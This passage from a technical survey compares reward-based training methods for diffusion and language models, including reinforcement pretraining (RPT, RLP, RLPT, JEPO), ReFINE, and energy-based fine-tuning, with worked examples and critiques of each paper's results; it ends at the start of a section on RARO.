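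Because images are continuous, unlike tokens, a diffusion sampler can be trained by backpropagation instead of the policy gradient. Each denoising step outputs a prediction plus noise, and if the noise stays fixed, the final image varies smoothly with the network's parameters. Backpropagation can then carry the critic's gradient through the whole chain. In expectation, the result equals the gradient that the policy gradient estimates.

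The policy gradient estimate is much noisier than the one from backpropagation. Suppose the reward is the total brightness of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, generated in one step. Raising any predicted value by one unit raises the expected reward by one, and backpropagation returns exactly 1 for every value. The policy gradient multiplies the noise in each value by a single score that also depends on the noise in the other 3,071 values. Even with the best constant baseline, its estimate for each value has a typical error of about 55.

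Backpropagation also has drawbacks. Fan and Lee note that it must keep every step in memory, that gradients can vanish or explode over a long chain, and that the critic must have a useful slope as well as useful scores. In their small two-dimensional tests, the two estimators performed about equally well with the same penalty on the critic. The policy gradient did slightly better with the baseline penalty, which doesn't control the critic's slope.

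These demands are smaller when the chain is short, and distillation can shorten it by training a student model to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher does in many. One form, progressive distillation, repeatedly halves the number of steps. In Fan and Lee's comparison on CIFAR-10 with eight steps, progressive distillation scored 2.57 and shortcut fine-tuning scored 2.64. A distilled student usually can't surpass its teacher, as Yoon and colleagues point out, but adversarial training on real images can remove that limit.

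*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026) combines the two. The student first learns to copy selected points on the teacher's path, given the teacher's previous state. It then runs on its own outputs, and a discriminator's gradient passes through all three of its steps. This second stage lowered FID on ImageNet from 5.23 to 1.11, better than the 1.42 reported for the teacher, which uses 500 network evaluations. Recall was 0.69, against 0.65 for the teacher, so the adversarial stage did not reduce sample diversity by this measure. The improvement depended on the discriminator's pretrained features. With weaker features for both the student and the discriminator, the second stage didn't improve FID.

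*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) extended adversarial training to SDXL, a large text-to-image model. Its one-step student starts with the teacher's weights and trains only on an adversarial loss, with a penalty that keeps the critic smooth. The student reached an FID of 11.03, better than its multi-step teacher. As in SeqGAN, the reward had to keep changing. The critic receives image features through a random mixing, and when that mixing stayed fixed, image quality improved quickly and then slowly deteriorated. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator and critic adapting to one view of the features. Redrawing the mixing periodically prevented it.

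No experiment compares these systems with shortcut fine-tuning on the same task. Still, there is little reason to accept the policy gradient's extra noise when the critic is differentiable and the sampler takes only a few steps.

### When a policy gradient is worth its variance

Longer chains strengthen the case for a policy gradient, because it can process one step at a time. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) shows that GRPO on a diffusion model can be read as estimating the same gradient as reward backpropagation, with more noise but without differentiating through the remaining steps. Backpropagating through only the last few steps also saves memory, but *ReDiF* (2025) points out that the earliest steps then get no credit. As a compromise, *VaRL* (2026) trains a second network to jump from a partly denoised image to the final one, so the gradient passes through one real step and the jump.

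A policy gradient is also useful when the reward has no usable gradient. A person's choice between two images or an image's file size can serve as a reward, but neither shows how to change each pixel to improve it. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), a paper on control, favours backpropagation when the reward and dynamics are smooth, and the policy gradient when transitions are discontinuous or highly random.

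Renoising is a discontinuous choice. The policy either continues denoising or returns to a particular noise level, and this decision changes how many steps follow. Ordinary backpropagation can't differentiate through the decision, even though the image at every step is continuous.

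## Reinforcement pretraining: predicting ordinary text for a reward

A language model normally predicts each token without writing anything first. In reinforcement pretraining, the model writes a reasoning trace before it predicts, and it earns a reward when the trace leads it to predict the real text. Ordinary text supplies the continuation without the reasoning behind it, just as the photographs used in SPIRAL didn't include the brushstrokes needed to paint them.

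Three methods with confusingly similar names appeared in 2025. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), by Dong, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT), by Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent, rewards it for predicting a next sentence with the right meaning. *RLP*, by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at NVIDIA, rewards a reasoning trace for making the real next token more probable.

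### Why the trace needs a reward

Let $s$ be the text so far, $x$ the real continuation and $c$ a trace. The probability that the model gives to $x$ after thinking is

$$p_\theta(x\mid s)=\sum_c \pi_\theta(c\mid s)\,p_\theta(x\mid s,c).$$

Likelihood training would raise the logarithm of this sum, but the sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10{,}240}$ traces of 2,048 tokens. Sampling a few traces and averaging $p_\theta(x\mid s,c)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the probability, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average.

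Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, instead maximise a lower bound. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid s,c)\big].$$

Suppose the model writes one of two traces equally often, and the real continuation has probability 0.5 after the good trace and 0.05 after the bad one. The continuation's overall probability is 0.275, with a logarithm of −1.29, while the bound is −1.84. The difference of 0.55 is the KL divergence from the model's distribution over traces to the same distribution reweighted by the probability each trace gives the continuation (here 10/11 and 1/11). The bound equals the log-probability only when every trace predicts the continuation equally well.

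For one sampled trace, the gradient of the bound is

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid s,c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid s)\;+\;\nabla\log p_\theta(x\mid s,c).$$

The term before the plus sign is a REINFORCE update to the trace, with the log-probability of the real continuation as the reward. The term after it is ordinary likelihood training on that continuation, with the trace added to the prefix. Reward training and likelihood training are therefore two parts of one gradient, and without a trace only the likelihood part remains. Averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, which rises to −1.57 in the example with two traces per estimate.

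Yunhao Tang and colleagues tested this method, JEPO, on questions with reference answers. On competition mathematics, it reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. On written proofs, which no simple program can check, it gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did. Removing the likelihood part of the gradient slowed learning on proofs and worsened the final result.

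### Right-or-wrong and log-likelihood rewards

RLP's reward for a trace is the gain in log-likelihood from having written it:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a trace. If the real token has probability 0.2 without a trace and 0.5 with one, the reward is $\log(0.5/0.2)=0.92$. The bad trace, which lowers the probability to 0.05, earns −1.39.

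In RPT, the model samples a prediction $y$ after the trace, and the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ exactly matches the start of the real continuation}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The match must end at a token boundary. A prediction may cover several tokens, but a correct one earns no more for being longer. The good trace now earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The difference is greater for surprising tokens. A trace that raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.30 every time in RLP. In RPT, even if all eight samples for that token had such a trace, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that any of them matched, and the model learns nothing from a group without a match.

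RPT's average reward over the good and bad traces is 0.275, which equals the overall probability of the continuation. Thinking raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.275, but RLP's average reward is −0.24 because the logarithm makes the penalty for the bad trace larger than the reward for the good one.

The two rewards also have different optima. In the three-output example, RPT's average exact-match reward for each output is that output's data probability. This is the fixed reward $p^*$ again, so the best policy maximises accuracy by always predicting A. RLP's log-likelihood reward is highest on average when the prediction after the trace matches the data probabilities. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, RLP's average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy.

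*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes a related objection. Text usually has several valid continuations, so a match with the recorded one is only a pseudo-reward. RLPT partly avoids this problem by having a judge model check whether the predicted sentence means the same as the start of the real continuation. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, so a paraphrase succeeds but an equally plausible sentence with a different meaning still fails. Li and colleagues at first required a match with exactly one sentence, which was too strict because predictions often ran on into the next. They also train the model to fill in a missing sentence when it can see the sentence that follows.

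*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on questions with reference answers. On short answers, right-or-wrong rewards gave good success rates but much worse perplexity than supervised fine-tuning, while log-probability rewards did well on both measures. On long answers, log-probability rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning traces became very short, so the model had mostly stopped reasoning. The long-answer result is less encouraging than JEPO's result on proofs.

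RLP's baseline has no effect on the update as the paper describes it. The algorithm subtracts the same baseline from every trace's reward for a token, then subtracts the group's mean reward, so the baseline cancels. The rewards of the good and bad traces differ from their mean by +1.15 and −1.15 whatever the baseline is. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that average scores ranged from 38.8 to 39.5 when they varied how quickly the copy was updated. If their code follows the published algorithm, that variation is noise between runs.

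The effective reward is then the log-probability of the real token, as in the REINFORCE part of JEPO's gradient. RLP leaves out the likelihood part of that gradient. The RLP paper's introduction describes alternating reinforcement and likelihood training, but in its method section, training uses no next-token loss and updates the network only through the trace tokens.

### What the training costs

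| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Next token or tokens | Next token | Next or missing sentence |
| Text | 4,428 competition problems with solutions | Web pages, papers, textbooks or reasoning data | Wikipedia, arXiv, online discussions and mathematics questions |
| Where it predicts | Tokens that a small model finds uncertain | One random token per document | Sentences above a minimum length |
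| Starting model | 14-billion-parameter reasoning model | Base models with 1.7, 12 and 14 billion parameters | Base models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Traces per prediction | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Longest output (tokens) | 8,192 | 2,048 | 8,192 |

Likelihood training predicts every token of a document in one parallel pass, while RPT can generate up to 65,536 tokens to train a single prediction. RPT's main run took 1,000 steps of 256 predictions, with eight traces per prediction, or about two million traces in total. RLPT has the same maximum number of tokens per prediction, and a judge must also read every prediction.

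RLP could reward every token, but its developers chose one per document to limit computation. In their 200-step experiments, they rewarded 102,400 of the documents' 170 million tokens. In a timing test on the same hardware and batch size, an RLP step took 12.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 for supervised training.

### Comparisons with further likelihood training

RPT's main test measures how often the model predicts the next token correctly in held-out mathematics solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with tokens grouped by how uncertain the original model was.

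| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Before RPT, writing a trace first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, writing a trace first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The model did very poorly at first when it wrote a trace, partly because it had never done this task. Rewording the prompt alone could double its initial accuracy from 3 to 6 percent. The more relevant gain is the three to four points over direct prediction. But the model that predicts directly had no further training on such solutions, so the table doesn't show how much of this gain comes from the reward and how much from more practice on the same kind of text.

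Dong and colleagues include a likelihood-trained control in a test on mathematics questions. The original model scored 51.2 percent, the RPT model 56.3 percent, and a model with further next-token training on the same text only 10.7 percent. The original model had learned to write long reasoning traces, and training it on finished solutions probably made it stop writing them. The control is therefore evidence that this kind of likelihood training can damage a reasoning model, but it is weak evidence about how well likelihood training works on a base model.

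The RLP experiments have more useful controls. The table compares RLP with next-token training, each applied to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on a billion tokens of general text. The published mathematics averages divide the sum of five scores by six, so the table gives recalculated averages.

| Tests | Original | Next-token training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.2 | 36.9 | 38.1 |
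| Science and general knowledge | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics, after identical post-training | 41.2 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| Science and general knowledge, after identical post-training | 42.4 | 42.7 | 45.7 |

In mathematics, RLP's initial lead over next-token training was only about one point. Its lead in science was larger partly because the control's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 50.1 to 42.0.

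These runs match the amount of text but not the computation. In a compute-matched comparison, RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning data raised the overall average from 34.2 to 43.4, while next-token training on 6 billion tokens reached 38.0. (An appendix gives 35.6 for the control, but the main results list that figure for another run.) Likelihood training seems to have had the larger compute budget. RLP's listed settings allow at most 3.4 billion trace tokens, and generating and training on them would take less computation than next-token training on 6 billion tokens.

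The control's learning rate is a bigger concern. It peaked at one millionth, the same as RLP's, while Li and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for their supervised stage. A rate that suits reinforcement learning may be too low for next-token training, so tuning the control's rate separately might narrow the gap.

RLP's developers also tested RPT on the 1.7-billion-parameter base model. After training on the same mathematics documents, the model averaged 41.7 with RPT and 43.4 with RLP, even though RPT rewarded many more tokens. When both methods rewarded the same number of tokens on another dataset, the model scored 35.7 with RPT and 42.9 with RLP. The original model scores about 34 or 35 on these tests, so RPT hardly helped on the second dataset. This fits the expectation that a model learns little from a right-or-wrong reward when its predictions are rarely correct, but the comparison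 needs independent confirmation because RLP's developers ran it.

The evidence for RLPT is harder to interpret because the comparison is with the fine-tuned model before RLPT, which had no further training on the same text. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RLPT raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 31.3 to 39.4 percent and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 20.6 to 27.2. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers reached 27.6 on AIME from the same starting point, and doing RLPT first raised that to 29.9. RLPT alone came close to matching training with an answer checker, although the RLPT data also included mathematics questions and answers. The gains varied with the model, and Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score stayed at 59.4.

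### A stage on top of likelihood training

None of the three methods replaces likelihood training. RPT started with a model that had already learned from another model's reasoning traces, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it as small-scale pretraining from scratch. RLPT needs supervised fine-tuning first so that the model can follow the instruction to predict a sentence. RLP starts directly from a base model, but its reward is a log-likelihood computed by the same network, so the reward is informative only if the network already predicts text reasonably well.

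The earliest test of RLP began after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the usual amount for that 12-billion-parameter model. A further billion tokens of RLP raised the overall average from 12.1 to 24.1 and the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 29.6 to 81.4 percent. The model probably already knew much of the mathematics and learned to write out its reasoning before answering, since rewards on one token per document seem unlikely to have taught it that much.

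RLP on ordinary web pages gave an average of 42.1, close to the 43.4 from reasoning data. When training limited traces to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5, far below the untrained model's 34.0, perhaps because the model also kept its reasoning brief on the tests. After RLP, a later checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 18.5 points higher than its likelihood-trained counterpart, but the gap shrank to 2.8 points after both had the same post-training.

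A base model's score also depends on how it is tested. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists an MMLU score of 62.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, while the RLP paper reports only 50.1 for the same model before RLP training and 56.1 after it. Part of RLP's reported improvement may therefore come from the model learning to answer in the format of the tests. The smaller lead that remains after identical post-training is better evidence of a lasting benefit.

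The quality of the likelihood stage still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. The rewards measured success at a task rather than resemblance to text.

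RLP uses one network both to write the trace and to measure how much it helps, so the model could find shortcuts instead of useful reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 traces and found them grammatical and relevant. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) uses one model to write a forecast of a hidden passage and another to measure how much the forecast raises the passage's log-likelihood, compared with a control that has the same budget. The score limits the loss from any one token, because a single token that the forecast makes extremely improbable could otherwise outweigh an improvement in all the others. The paper presents this method mainly as a benchmark, with training as a possible use.

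### Rewards without a written trace

LoopRPT applies the log-likelihood reward to Ouro, a model that refines its internal state by passing it through the same layers up to four times. The action is when to stop. The reward for stopping after pass $k$ is

$$R(k)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},h_k)-b-\lambda_t(k-k_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $h_k$ is the internal state, $b$ is the log-probability that a slowly updated teacher gives the real token at its own stopping point, $k_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda_t$ sets the penalty for extra passes. On the 2.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.4 to 37.2 percent when the model chose when to stop, while the average number of passes fell from 3.51 to 2.28.

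LoopRPT keeps a next-token loss alongside the reward. It also needs sampling much less than the other methods do. It has only four stopping points, so for a given sequence of internal states, training could compute the expected reward exactly by summing over them.

Next-sequence prediction drops the reasoning step. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fast-weight models, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier token, but a fast-weight model must keep overwriting its memory, so its own mistakes can corrupt the stored information. In the paper's tests, the internal states produced by generated text differed from those produced by real text more in fast-weight models than in transformers. Exposure bias may therefore matter more for this architecture than the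 earlier tests on transformers suggest.

Their method, ReFINE, divides a document into chunks and picks one position in each, favouring those where the next token is uncertain. The model continues the text from there for a few tokens, and its reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(h^{\text{gen}}_{t+j},\,h^{\text{real}}_{t+j}\big),$$

the average cosine similarity between the model's internal states for the $k$ generated tokens and for the real ones. A continuation can thus earn a high reward without using the same words. ReFINE then applies GRPO and adds the ordinary next-token loss to prevent forgetting. It compares rewards across positions in a document instead of across several continuations of one prefix, so an easy position can make a mediocre continuation look good, which adds noise.

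The table gives average scores on 12 long-document tasks after training on 200 million tokens of text similar to the original pretraining data.

| Model | Before | Next-token training | ReFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 13.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 14.2 | 15.7 | 17.0 |

ReFINE also improved next-token accuracy on book text more than next-token training did. The two methods used the same amount of text, but ReFINE needed extra computation to generate continuations. Scores were highest with five-token continuations and fell at seven. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the similarity reward is worse at telling good continuations from bad ones at that length. Replacing similarity with the share of tokens that match exactly lowered the averages only to 16.6 and 16.5. Most of the improvement over next-token training therefore didn't depend on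 rewarding similar meaning, and may have come from training the model to continue its own text.

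## Energy-based fine-tuning: a reward for matching features of real text

ReFINE rewards a continuation when its internal states resemble those of the real text. Used alone, such a reward is highest when the model always writes the continuation that is most similar to real text on average. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that lowers a sample's reward when it resembles the model's other samples. The method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), needs no answer checker, preference data or trained discriminator.

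### The objective and the reward

A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the feature network. It reads a context $c$ followed by a completion $y$ and returns a vector $\phi_c(y)$, built from its activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth, with each part scaled to length 1. The objective compares average features:

$$L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_c\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}[\phi_c(\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[\phi_c(y)]\,\Big\|^2$$

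For each context, the feature-matching loss is the square of an integral probability metric whose critics are weighted sums of the features. A dataset usually has only one real completion per context, so the average features of real completions are unknown. Using the features of that one completion instead adds the variance of the real features to the expected loss. This variance doesn't depend on the model, so the expected gradient stays the same.

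Write $\mu_\theta$ for the model's average features. The loss for one real completion is then

$$\|\mu_\theta-\phi_c(y)\|^2=\mu_\theta\cdot\mu_\theta-2\,\mu_\theta\cdot\phi_c(y)+\text{constant}.$$

By the identity behind REINFORCE, $\nabla\mu_\theta=\mathbb{E}[\phi_c(\hat y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid c)]$. Lowering the loss is therefore a policy-gradient update with the reward

$$r(\hat y)=\underbrace{2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\phi_c(y)}_{\text{alignment}}-\underbrace{2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\mu_\theta}_{\text{diversity penalty}}.$$

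The three-output example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose A, B and C have the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average alignment reward for each output is then twice its data probability. Without the penalty, this is just the earlier fixed reward $p^*$ doubled, and it would lead the model to produce only A. The penalty subtracts twice the model's probability, leaving rewards of −0.2 for A, 0 for B and +0.2 for C. These rewards shrink to zero as the model approaches the data, and there is no discriminator to retrain.

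EBFT estimates $\mu_\theta$ for each sample from the other samples for the same context. For example, suppose the context is "The kids were excited because" and the real completion is "their class was going to the zoo". If the features measure how much a completion concerns outings and school, say the real completion has the invented feature values (0.8, 0.6).

| Sample | Features | Alignment | Diversity penalty | Reward |
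|---|---|---|---|---|
| the circus was in town | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| the fair was in town | (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| school was over | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

"School was over" is the least similar to the real completion but gets the highest reward, because the other two samples already describe outings. EBFT then subtracts a baseline from each sample's reward, which is the average reward the other samples would have had without that sample. The final weights are −0.8, −0.8 and +1.6.

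The experiments depart from this derivation in several ways. Some features vary together and could dominate the distance, so Jelassi and colleagues whiten them, rescaling the feature space until the samples spread equally in every direction. But they draw only four samples per context, and the features have thousands of dimensions. According to a lemma in their appendix, whitening in this case makes any two different samples exactly perpendicular. The diversity penalty is therefore zero unless two of the four completions have identical features, so in practice it discourages copies but not paraphrases.

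They also rescale the alignment term, which would otherwise be too weak, and acknowledge that the resulting update doesn't minimise any explicit loss. They sample from the model at a temperature of 0.6, so training compares real text with text from a sharpened version of the model.

### Many short completions from one text

Sampling one completion per training text would waste most of the text, so EBFT starts completions at regular intervals along it. Jelassi and colleagues call this strided block-parallel sampling. With a text of 12 tokens, a spacing (stride) of 4 and completions of 4 tokens, there are two contexts:

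| Context | Real completion | Generated completion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–4 | Tokens 5–8 | 4 new tokens |
| Tokens 1–8 | Tokens 9–12 | 4 new tokens |

Each call to the model produces the next token of both completions, so four calls are enough. Generating the completions one after the other would take eight. An attention mask controls which tokens each position can use, so each new token depends only on its own context and the earlier tokens of its own completion.

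The coding experiments use texts of up to 1,024 tokens, with a stride and completion length of 8. A full-length text supplies 127 contexts, and eight calls generate all 127 completions. The feature network then processes them together.

This makes the method feasible but still slow. One pass through 100,000 coding examples took about 36 hours with an unoptimised implementation, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning on one graphics processor. Reinforcement learning with unit tests took about 28 hours on two processors. The short completions also limit how much the model learns from its own text, because each one begins from a real prefix and stops after eight tokens.

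### The energy-based interpretation

The method's name comes from a version with a KL penalty. Many distributions can have the same average features, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $q$, selects among them. If the penalty has weight $1/\beta$, the best distribution is

$$\rho^*(y\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z_c}\,q(y\mid c)\,e^{-\chi_c\cdot\phi_c(y)}.$$

This has the form of the KL-regularised optimum, with a weighted sum of the features as the reward. An energy-based model assigns each output a number, called its energy, and makes low-energy outputs more probable. Here the energy is $\chi_c\cdot\phi_c(y)$. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the best weights $\chi_c$ maximise the likelihood of the real completions, subject to a limit on the size of the weights that depends on $\beta$. Feature matching with a KL penalty is therefore maximum likelihood within a restricted family of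 models, which reweight the starting model's outputs according to their features.

However, the KL penalty is zero in every experiment, and EBFT never computes $\chi_c$. Only a small learning rate and, in some runs, an added cross-entropy loss keep the trained models near the starting model.

### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with answers and, separately, on 40,000 samples of raw Python code. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing unit tests on the programming questions and BLEU as the reward for translation. There was no reinforcement learning baseline for raw code because it has no tests to provide a reward.

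In the table, accuracy is a percentage measured at temperature zero and averaged over programming benchmarks. COMET is a learned score of translation quality. CE is cross-entropy on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Training | Questions: accuracy | CE | Raw code: accuracy | CE | Translation: COMET | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 0.338 | 47.3 | 0.631 | 0.644 | 1.870 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3 | 0.289 | 50.4 | 0.501 | 0.717 | 1.782 |
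| Tests or BLEU as reward | 53.5 | 0.774 | – | – | 0.697 | 2.454 |
| The same, after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | 0.389 | – | – | 0.724 | 2.311 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 0.207 | 54.8 | 0.499 | 0.725 | 1.670 |
| EBFT after supervised fine-tuning | 53.4 | 0.190 | 53.6 | 0.481 | 0.734 | 1.671 |

On programming questions, EBFT performed about as well as training with unit tests, without needing to run any tests, and it kept more variety in the model's answers. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 77.1 percent of problems after EBFT, 75.2 percent after training with tests and 72.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. On languages other than Python, all of which were absent from the training data, accuracy started at 50.6 percent, fell to 46.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 52.4 percent after EBFT.

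The translation result is more mixed. EBFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning came from noisy Reddit comments, where it scored 0.737 against 0.703. On WMT'22, a benchmark of news and general text, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher (0.747 against 0.740), except when EBFT started from a supervised model.

The table reports each method's best results, but EBFT was tried with nine combinations of settings, supervised fine-tuning with four and reinforcement learning with two. EBFT also improved larger models, raising accuracy on the HumanEval programming test from 37 to 60 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 55 to 69 percent for one with 7 billion. But these tests compare EBFT only with the original models.

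As evidence of exposure bias, Jelassi and colleagues show that the feature-matching error grows with completion length after supervised fine-tuning. They also prove that even a perfect model's error would not fall with length, because the features of longer real completions vary at least as much as those of shorter ones. Their blog post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), omits this caveat and treats the whole increase as a failure of supervised training. A better sign is that EBFT had a lower error than supervised fine-tuning at every length tested, including lengths well beyond eight tokens.

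### Why cross-entropy can fall below the supervised result

EBFT reached a held-out cross-entropy of 0.207 on programming questions, compared with 0.289 for supervised fine-tuning. This is surprising because supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, though only on the training examples, which doesn't guarantee the lowest value on held-out text.

Part of the explanation is that the two objectives are related. With whitening, the feature-matching loss approximates part of the chi-squared divergence,

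$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{(p^*(y)-p_\theta(y))^2}{p_\theta(y)},$$

and half of this divergence is close to the forward KL when the model is close to the data. In the three-output example, half the chi-squared divergence is 0.058 and the forward KL is 0.047. Lowering one therefore tends to lower the other.

This explains why cross-entropy falls, but not why it falls further than in supervised training. Roughly half of EBFT's lead comes from adding likelihood training back, as a cross-entropy term in the full loss, $L_{\text{FM}}+\gamma L_{\text{CE}}$. Cross-entropy reached about 0.21 with $\gamma=0.1$ and about 0.25 with feature matching alone. Extra optimisation may explain some of the rest. The listed batch sizes imply at least four times as many updates per pass through the data as in supervised fine-tuning, though at a lower learning rate, and no experiment gave the two methods equal computation.

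The lead is convincing only on the programming questions. On raw code the two methods nearly tied, and supervised fine-tuning had the lowest cross-entropy in the plots of the full parameter search. The supervised baseline's results in translation were strange, since one pass of training raised cross-entropy from 1.870 to 2.647, while the best longer run ended at 1.782.

### What a fixed feature network misses

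Jelassi and colleagues point out that if the features are rich enough for their averages to determine the distribution, only the data distribution gives zero loss. They hypothesise that their features come close to this. The features can't determine the distribution exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ completions of eight tokens, and a few thousand averages can't determine the probability of each.

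Suppose half the real completions have features (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while half the model's have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the loss is zero even though the model never produces a real completion. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) matches each feature's standard deviation as well as its mean, which would detect this error, but according to the paper, its loss still does not match the full feature distribution.

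*Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov et al., 2026) replaces the dot product between feature vectors with a Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, so that the loss compares whole feature distributions. With $\sigma=1$, this change raises the loss in the two-dimensional case from 0 to 0.40.

They tested the idea on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once. On school mathematics problems, the kernel gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than matching averages. Without the term that pushes samples apart, accuracy fell, and models that work with continuous vectors soon collapsed. For a model with 16 billion parameters, 400 training steps raised accuracy on two programming tests from 83.5 to 85.9 percent and from 79.2 to 83.0 percent, although another model had written the reference answers. These results are the closest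 thing to an independent replication of EBFT, but they support feature matching in general more than matching averages.

The EBFT ablations also raise doubts about what the learned features contribute. Averaging the features over all tokens or removing whitening hurt performance the most. Replacing the feature network with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference, and giving it random weights hurt only modestly. A random network has learned nothing about meaning, so much of the reward probably comes from token overlap. ReFINE's results also suggest this, since rewarding exact token matches worked almost as well as rewarding similar internal states.

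A generator could exploit a fixed network by changing its text in ways that don't affect the features, since such changes don't lower its reward. The experiments show no clear sign of this, and generating only eight tokens from a real prefix leaves little room for it. The diversity penalty also helps. When Jelassi and colleagues halved or removed it without adding a cross-entropy loss, held-out cross-entropy rose during training. Longer completions would be a harder test. Lara and Domingo-Enrich report in *New fine-tuning of language models* that Microsoft already uses EBFT internally, but they give no results from that use.

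Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) object in *Right in the Right Way* that EBFT can correct only the differences that its fixed features measure, whereas a discriminator trained alongside the generator can learn to detect new ones. They did not test EBFT. When their own discriminator was given complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became more stable when they gave the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

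## RARO and RAL: language models that judge whether an answer is real

A pretrained language model is a much more capable discriminator than the small networks in SeqGAN and ScratchGAN. It can also keep learning as the generator improves, unlike the fixed feature network in energy-based fine-tuning. RARO and RAL are the two most thorough recent tests of this approach. Both reward a language model when the discriminator mistakes its answer for one from the dataset. They train on questions and finished answers, without reasoning traces or an answer checker.

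### Imitation learning and TextGAIL

The approach comes from research on imitating experts in control tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, explains that this is often slow because each revision of the reward requires solving another reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon avoided this repeated training in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) by training the policy against a discriminator, as in a GAN, with the expert's behaviour as the real examples.

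In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. Crowd workers preferred TextGAIL's story endings in 60.5 percent of comparisons and a likelihood-trained model's in 23.4 percent. For news sentences written without a prompt, they preferred each model in 44.2 percent. Besides the discriminator's reward, the generator also learned from human-written texts, which carried a constant reward and at first made up 30 percent of its training batches. This is close to mixing in likelihood training. Doing the same with a reasoning model would require human-written reasoning traces.

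### How RARO learns a reward

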